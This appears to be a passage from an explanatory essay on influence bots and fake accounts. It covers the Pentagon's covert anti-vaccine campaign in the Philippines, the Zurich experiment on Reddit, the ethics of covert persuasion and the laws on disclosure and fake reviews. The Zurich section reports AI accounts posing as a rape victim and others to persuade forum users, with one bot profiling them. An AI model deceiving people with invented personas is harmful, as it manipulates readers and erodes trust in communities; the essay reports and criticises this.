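The officers involved had reasons. Chinese officials had suggested without evidence that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and Chinese operatives ran fake accounts of their own. China was also gaining influence by offering vaccines to other countries while the United States vaccinated its own population first. One senior officer said, “We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud.”

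China's deception can't justify this campaign, because the people the campaign deceived and put at risk were Filipinos. At least six senior American diplomats had objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The United States could also have competed openly by sharing more vaccine.

Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but that figure doesn't measure the campaign's effect, because the first vaccine had arrived that March and a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary.

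The vaccination bots and the Sinovac accounts pushed people in opposite directions, and both sets of operators presumably believed in their cause. A rule that permits deception for good causes would leave operators to judge their own. It would also permit deception that could damage the cause if discovered. The CIA once used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The revelation led to a backlash against polio vaccination, including attacks on health workers. A parent who learns that the friendly mothers recommending a vaccine were software may also turn against vaccination.

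The Defense Department later told the Philippine government that it had “made some missteps in our Covid-related messaging”, according to The Express Tribune. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that neither government had published the document with the admission. The department now requires commanders to work closely with American diplomats on such operations. But its audit faulted the contractor, General Dynamics IT, for not hiding the accounts' origin well enough. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

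### Advertising and public relations

Advertisers also repeat themselves, appeal to emotion and pay to be heard more often than their rivals. Like bot operators, they can be accused of buying an unequal voice. Their only stronger defence is that viewers can see that thirty advertisements come from one company and can discount what it says about itself.

Much advertising is less open. Susser and colleagues criticise "native advertising", which imitates the news or posts around it, because readers need special vigilance to recognise it. Samsung's paid forum writers in Taiwan similarly disguised publicity as ordinary conversation. Comparing bots with advertising therefore weakens the bot operator's defence, since people have most reason to object to the kinds of publicity that most resemble bots. Susser and colleagues argue that society should stop tolerating hidden influence in advertising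 merely because it is familiar.

### Anonymous speakers and creative bots

Anonymity protects people who would face punishment or harassment for speaking under their own names. Lamo and Calo mention the Federalist Papers, which appeared anonymously in New York newspapers in the 1780s and helped win support for the US Constitution. Someone who runs a fake persona does more than withhold a name, because they invent a false one, often with a home town and experiences that readers treat as evidence. The three men who wrote the Federalist Papers also shared one pen name, which made their side look smaller than it was. A dissident who opens a new account each time the police find the old one has several identities too, but she isn't using them to look like a crowd.

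Lamo and Calo also defend bots as a new form of expression. One Twitter bot found accidental haiku in people's tweets, and some artistic bots work best if the audience can't tell whether they are automated. Research bots may need to look human too. When the political scientist Kevin Munger had bots rebuke people for racist tweets, the rebukes worked best when they seemed to come from white men with many followers.

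Munger's bots deceived people about who was speaking, and their influence depended partly on the race they pretended to be. Anyone who approves of that experiment but condemns other covert persuasion needs to justify the difference on grounds other than the method, such as the mildness of the message or the value of the result.

*Regulating Bot Speech* warns mainly that broad laws requiring bots to identify themselves could force real people to give up their anonymity to prove they are human. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* likewise warns that careless labelling laws could suppress the voices they are meant to protect. These are good reasons for governments to be careful, but a person can have a legal right to do something wrong, so they don't excuse an operator who invents two hundred angry customers.

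### When the effects are small

The best studies found that Russian posts had no detectable effect on Americans' attitudes in 2016, and that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks had only a very small effect. An operator could therefore argue that bots do too little harm to worry about, but people who pay for bots presumably expect them to have an effect.

Susser and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, manipulation happens only if it affects someone's decision. They therefore judge a practice by what a reasonable person would expect it to do. They also think a person can be manipulated and still make the choice they would have made anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

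A botnet whose only followers are other bots has wronged hardly anyone, however bad its operator's intentions. But small effects on large audiences add up. If a million people see posts against a vaccine and one in a thousand refuses it as a result, a thousand people go without protection, and a survey of a few thousand people would probably not detect the change. The size of the effect matters more for deciding how far governments should go in restricting speech than for judging whether the operator did wrong.

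### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A 2025 scandal tested several of these defences. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than a thousand comments. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* says the research group counted 13 accounts, though Willison writes of dozens. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to make the comments more effective. The invented characters included a rape victim, a trauma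 counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views.

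That last point is the best of the four, but the users had invited arguments from people. The invented experiences also made the comments more than arguments, because readers take an account from a rape victim as testimony. The study could also have had both secrecy and consent. In the British experiments that compared AI with champion debaters, participants agreed to take part in a study without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

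Critics also objected to the harm done to the forum. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they couldn't. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025) calls the experiment unethical. The university whose researchers ran the experiment had initially told the moderators that the risks, "e.g. trauma", were minimal. An ethics review that considers only distress to individual users will miss damage to a community's trust, which can happen even if the bots persuade nobody.

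The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who ask first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on unwitting users, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). But a test on old posts can't show how people in a live forum respond to an AI. A drawback of the ban on such experiments is that the effects of AI accounts on real platforms remain largely unmeasured.

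The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but said it had no power to block publication. After the story spread, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said it would review how it assesses such studies. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment “improper and highly unethical”, and the company was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

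### Who is harmed in politics and in commerce

| Who | Possible harm | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | They vote on false evidence, or live with the result of other people doing so | The next election, often years away |
| Customers | They avoid a good product or choose a bad one | Usually the next purchase |
| Employees | They lose shifts or jobs if sales fall | Depends on finding other work |
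| Shareholders | They sell at a price that the campaign pushed down | None for those who sold |
| Candidate or company attacked | Lost votes or sales, and a damaged reputation | Easier with money, lawyers and attention from the press |

Political deception usually harms more people than deception about a company, because an election result binds everyone, including those who never saw a bot. Somebody who avoids Cracker Barrel because of a fake boycott can go back next week, and other customers can keep eating there in the meantime. Susser and colleagues also think that making one's own choices matters more in politics than in shopping.

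Employees and shareholders complicate the comparison, since a waiter may lose shifts despite having no part in the logo change and believing none of the posts. If bots helped cause the fall in Cracker Barrel's share price, investors who sold just before it recovered bore part of the loss.

A company targeted by influence bots has a weaker claim to have been wronged than a voter or a candidate. In their 2019 article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues call the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than economic loss. A restaurant chain can lose money, but it has no opinions for an operator to manipulate and no private life to invade. Large companies also have plenty of means to reply, and the public needs to be able to criticise them harshly. An openly labelled bot such as the Gender Pay Gap Bot may embarrass a company without wronging it.

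But a company's weaker claim doesn't reduce the wrong done to the people the operator deceives. A customer misled about a phone is wronged as much as a voter misled about a policy, even if less depends on it. Some commercial choices also matter more than most votes. The Pentagon's campaign attacked a company's vaccine, and the people with the most to lose were Filipinos deciding whether to get vaccinated. Fake reviews of a small restaurant threaten its owner's livelihood, so there is little difference between harming the company and harming the person.

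### Calling real critics bots

Calling a real critic a bot also deceives the public about who is speaking and how many people agree. If 100 customers complain about a car and the manufacturer convinces everyone that 60 of them are bots, the public counts only 40 complaints. The 60 customers are also insulted by an accusation that is hard to disprove.

Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric Twitter user who keeps criticising a local politician. The politician suspects a bot and asks a prosecutor to enforce a law that requires bots to identify themselves. The prosecutor can't investigate without finding out who runs the account, so the critic may have to give up anonymity to prove that they are human. In 2019 a person could usually prove this by holding a conversation, but language models have since made that much weaker evidence.

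Governments have dismissed dissidents as bots, and companies have similar reasons to dismiss unhappy customers this way. It is hard to prove that a company did so knowingly, because that would require evidence of what its managers believed. An honest company can also mistake customers for bots. If Cracker Barrel's chief executive had blamed bots for the logo dispute, she might have ignored the roughly two thirds of the criticism that the company's own consultants didn't attribute to them.

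Firms that sell detection look more useful when they find more bots. That doesn't mean they invent bots, but even an honest mistake can discredit real people. In the Nike boycott, for example, many of the accounts that two firms found suspicious may have belonged to real people. Academic researchers have made the same mistake, but in the study of vaccine-critical tweets, outsiders could discover it because the researchers shared their list of suspected bots. When a firm announces a percentage without its error rate or any accounts that others can check, outsiders can't discover whether it has wrongly accused real people.

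Bot operators can also benefit from these accusations. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some may welcome the exposure of their own bots, because it makes people doubt everyone else online. Each discovery of a real botnet also makes the next false accusation easier to believe.

Lamo and Calo suggest letting a platform or another third party confirm that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who that person is. They also suggest penalties for trying to silence people by falsely reporting them as bots. Such penalties would have to spare honest mistakes, or people would be afraid to report real botnets.

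A company can often deal with a complaint without knowing who wrote it. If hundreds of accounts say that a car's door handles jam in cold weather, engineers can test the handles. If the handles jam, the company has a fault to fix, even if every account was fake. If they don't, it can publish the results for real customers.

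## Laws, platform rules and professional codes

Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union regulate parts of the influence-bot trade, such as undisclosed automation, fake reviews, phone numbers and foreign sponsors, but none bans all influence bots. Platforms have added their own rules.

### Disclosure

California's bot law has applied since 1 July 2019, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California under three conditions:

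1. The operator intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
2. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message.
3. The operator wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

A prosecutor has to prove all three conditions, so the law has large gaps. A bot that reposts a true article hides its identity but may not deceive anyone about the content. The third condition covers encouraging a purchase, not discouraging one, so the bots that called for a boycott of Cracker Barrel would probably fall outside the law unless a rival ran them to win customers. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is wholly or almost wholly automated, which excludes sock puppets.

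No official appears to have brought a public case under the law. A bill to rewrite it passed the state Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains four disclosure duties, two for providers, who develop AI systems, and two for deployers, who use them.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
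| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
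| Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The later date in the second row comes from the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). All four duties therefore apply as of December 2026, but one technical part of the marking duty, which requires watermark detectors to work with each other, does not apply until 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*.

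Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, an agency that has ChatGPT write 500 posts about an election is a deployer and may have to disclose that an AI wrote them. It is exempt if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency that builds its own conversational personas is probably a provider too, so it must make them identify themselves as AI. The Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who runs bots may not have a deployer's duties. Article 50 doesn't cover bots that only like posts or paste copied messages, because they don't generate anything.

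National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL, *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*). The European Commission published guidelines in July, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. No authority appears to have announced a fine yet.

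### Fake reviews and bought followers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule on reviews and testimonials that took effect on 21 October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the banned practices, which include writing or buying fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and buying or selling fake followers, likes or views. Courts can impose penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

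A hotelier who pays for one-star reviews of a competing hotel breaks this rule. But a "consumer review" has to appear on a site or platform that collects reviews, so a hostile post on X usually doesn't count. The ban on fake followers covers only commercial purposes, so it doesn't apply to a candidate who buys followers to look popular with voters.

Enforcement began on 22 December 2025 with warning letters to ten companies, which the FTC didn't name. The first case involving bots followed in April 2026, against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews and that bot-run profiles had posed as real users and commented on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. According to the complaint, as reported by Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*, TruHeight had bought more than 150 such profiles.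 The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but because the company and its two owners can't afford the full sum, it suspends the rest once they have paid $750,000.

In May 2026 the US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair businesses and reviewed them itself. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Both cases concern companies promoting themselves.

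The FTC has meanwhile become more lenient towards toolmakers. In 2024 it banned the AI writing service Rytr from generating reviews. In December 2025 it decided that its complaint had been legally insufficient and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, Mondaq reports.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned writing or commissioning fake reviews since April 2025, and it requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 it also obtained commitments from Google and Amazon, under older law, to act against businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews.

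### Phone numbers

A SIM farm is a device that can use five or more SIM cards. Criminals use SIM farms to send scam texts, and the same equipment can receive the codes that platforms send to new accounts. The government announced Britain's ban on SIM farms in April 2025, which the University of Cambridge gives as the date of the ban itself. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The fraud minister, Lord Hanson, said in early November that the ban was in force.

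The Act makes it an offence to possess a SIM farm without a good reason or lawful authority, and the accused must prove the reason. Its examples of good reasons are broadcasting, public transport, telecoms networks and freight tracking. Suppliers must take reasonable steps to check a buyer's reason and must keep a record. The penalty is a fine, unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

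The police operation announced as the ban began was a fraud case. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reports eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen payment card details, but does not connect the equipment to influence bots.

In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords objected that the draft covered devices for physical SIM cards while the market was moving to embedded ones (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). If that gap remains, it matters for fake accounts, because the Cambridge researchers say platforms find it hard to distinguish a conventional carrier's embedded SIM from an ordinary customer's number.

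The ban also applies only domestically. Russia outlawed registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers, but vendors in Russia still sold codes for other countries. Raising the price of British codes to Japan's level, about fifty times as high, might deter a small trader but would hardly deter a government. Either could also buy foreign numbers for platforms that don't display users' phone numbers.

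### State-run accounts

American prosecutors have mostly used laws that have nothing to do with bots. In 2018 they charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and some of them with bank fraud and identity theft. Prosecutors could not arrest the Russians, and in 2020 the government dropped the charges against two of the companies.

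In 2024 prosecutors seized the two domains behind a Russian bot farm on X, on the grounds that buying them had violated sanctions and money laundering laws. The U.S. Department of Justice and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands also published technical details so that other platforms could find similar accounts. X removed the remaining bots voluntarily. Seizing domains doesn't require an arrest, but the operators can buy new ones.

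In February 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the foreign agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Britain, by contrast, made foreign interference an offence in its National Security Act 2023, and its Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with content that amounts to that offence.

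### Platforms

Platform rules, such as Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and X's ban on fake accounts and artificial amplification, are part of the contract between the platform and its users. The target of a bot network can therefore report it but usually can't force the platform to remove it. Removal rates vary widely.

The country labels that X introduced in November 2025 exposed some foreign accounts posing as American patriots, but the Cambridge researchers point out that many of the vendors they studied sell ways around them. The labels are therefore more useful for catching careless operators than for proving that an account is genuine.

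The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automation. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity.

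### Bell Pottinger's expulsion

Britain's Public Relations and Communications Association expelled Bell Pottinger in September 2017 and barred it from reapplying for at least five years. The Democratic Alliance, then South Africa's main opposition party, had filed a complaint. The association acted because the firm's campaign for the Gupta family was likely to inflame racial tension, so it didn't need to prove who ran the Twitter accounts.

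Under a professional code, a trade body can punish conduct that breaks no law. But membership is voluntary, sellers of fake accounts don't belong to trade bodies, and expulsion doesn't stop a firm from trading. Bell Pottinger collapsed within days of its expulsion because clients and investors left, and they would have had less reason to leave a little-known firm.

### What a company under attack can do

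Suppose 300 unidentified accounts attack a restaurant chain. A hundred say its food poisoned them, a hundred call it "woke", and a hundred share a true report of a failed hygiene inspection.

Defamation law helps only against the first hundred accounts, because it requires a false statement of fact. Calling the restaurant "woke" is an opinion, and the report is true. All 300 accounts give the false impression that 300 people are speaking, but that isn't a statement about the restaurant. In England, a company must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss.

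The company would then have to find someone to sue. In the United States, federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The company can sue unnamed defendants and ask a court to order the platform to hand over email addresses and login records. To protect anonymous critics, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound. If the operator used rented phone numbers and hid its location, the records may lead only to a vendor abroad. Such a case takes months, while Cracker Barrel dropped its new logo a week after announcing it.

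Unfair competition law avoids some of these problems but generally applies only against a business. American false advertising law covers commercial advertising and promotion, so it can be used against a rival that hires bots but not against an activist or a foreign state. Taiwan's regulator could fine Samsung without proving defamation, but it had leaked documents and payment records as evidence.

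The best early step for a company attacked by bots is to save the posts, since operators often delete them, and to send the platform evidence of the whole network, such as identical wording and posting times. Reporting accounts one by one gives the platform much less evidence. The police become useful if somebody demands money.

A candidate has different options:

| Problem | Company | Candidate |
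|---|---|---|
| False statements | Defamation law | Defamation law, with a high bar for public figures in the United States; in Britain, also an election offence |
| Fake reviews or bought popularity | FTC and Competition and Markets Authority | Outside the FTC's ban on fake followers |
| Secret foreign money | Few specific rules | Election law, such as the American ban on foreign spending |
| Strongest remedy | Damages or a court order | In some countries, a new election |

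In Britain, it is an offence to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct to affect an election result, unless the person had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas because his own campaign literature made false claims about an opponent. But when false claims come from bots whose operators nobody can identify, voiding the result punishes the voters and a candidate who may have had nothing to do with the bots.

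### Objections

Disclosure rules mainly constrain honest operators. The Gender Pay Gap Bot identified itself without any legal pressure, while a foreign intelligence service that already breaks sanctions won't label its bots. The rules are more effective against domestic businesses such as TruHeight, which had named owners, a bank account and a reason to settle. Disclosure and consumer laws can also reach domestic agencies and contractors that sell influence bot services, if investigators can trace the payments.

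Identity checks would make networks of fake accounts more expensive, but they would also expose people who have good reasons to hide their names. From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify users' identities before letting them post. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear drop in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. Making websites hold such records also puts personal data at risk. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services.

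Governments may also use these powers against critics, and Shanghai's campaign against "irrational" consumer protests could allow that. The risk is lower if a law requires proof of a specific deception, such as a customer who doesn't exist, and leaves the decision to a court. California's bot law is narrow in this way, which protects ordinary speakers but is also partly why the law is hard to use.
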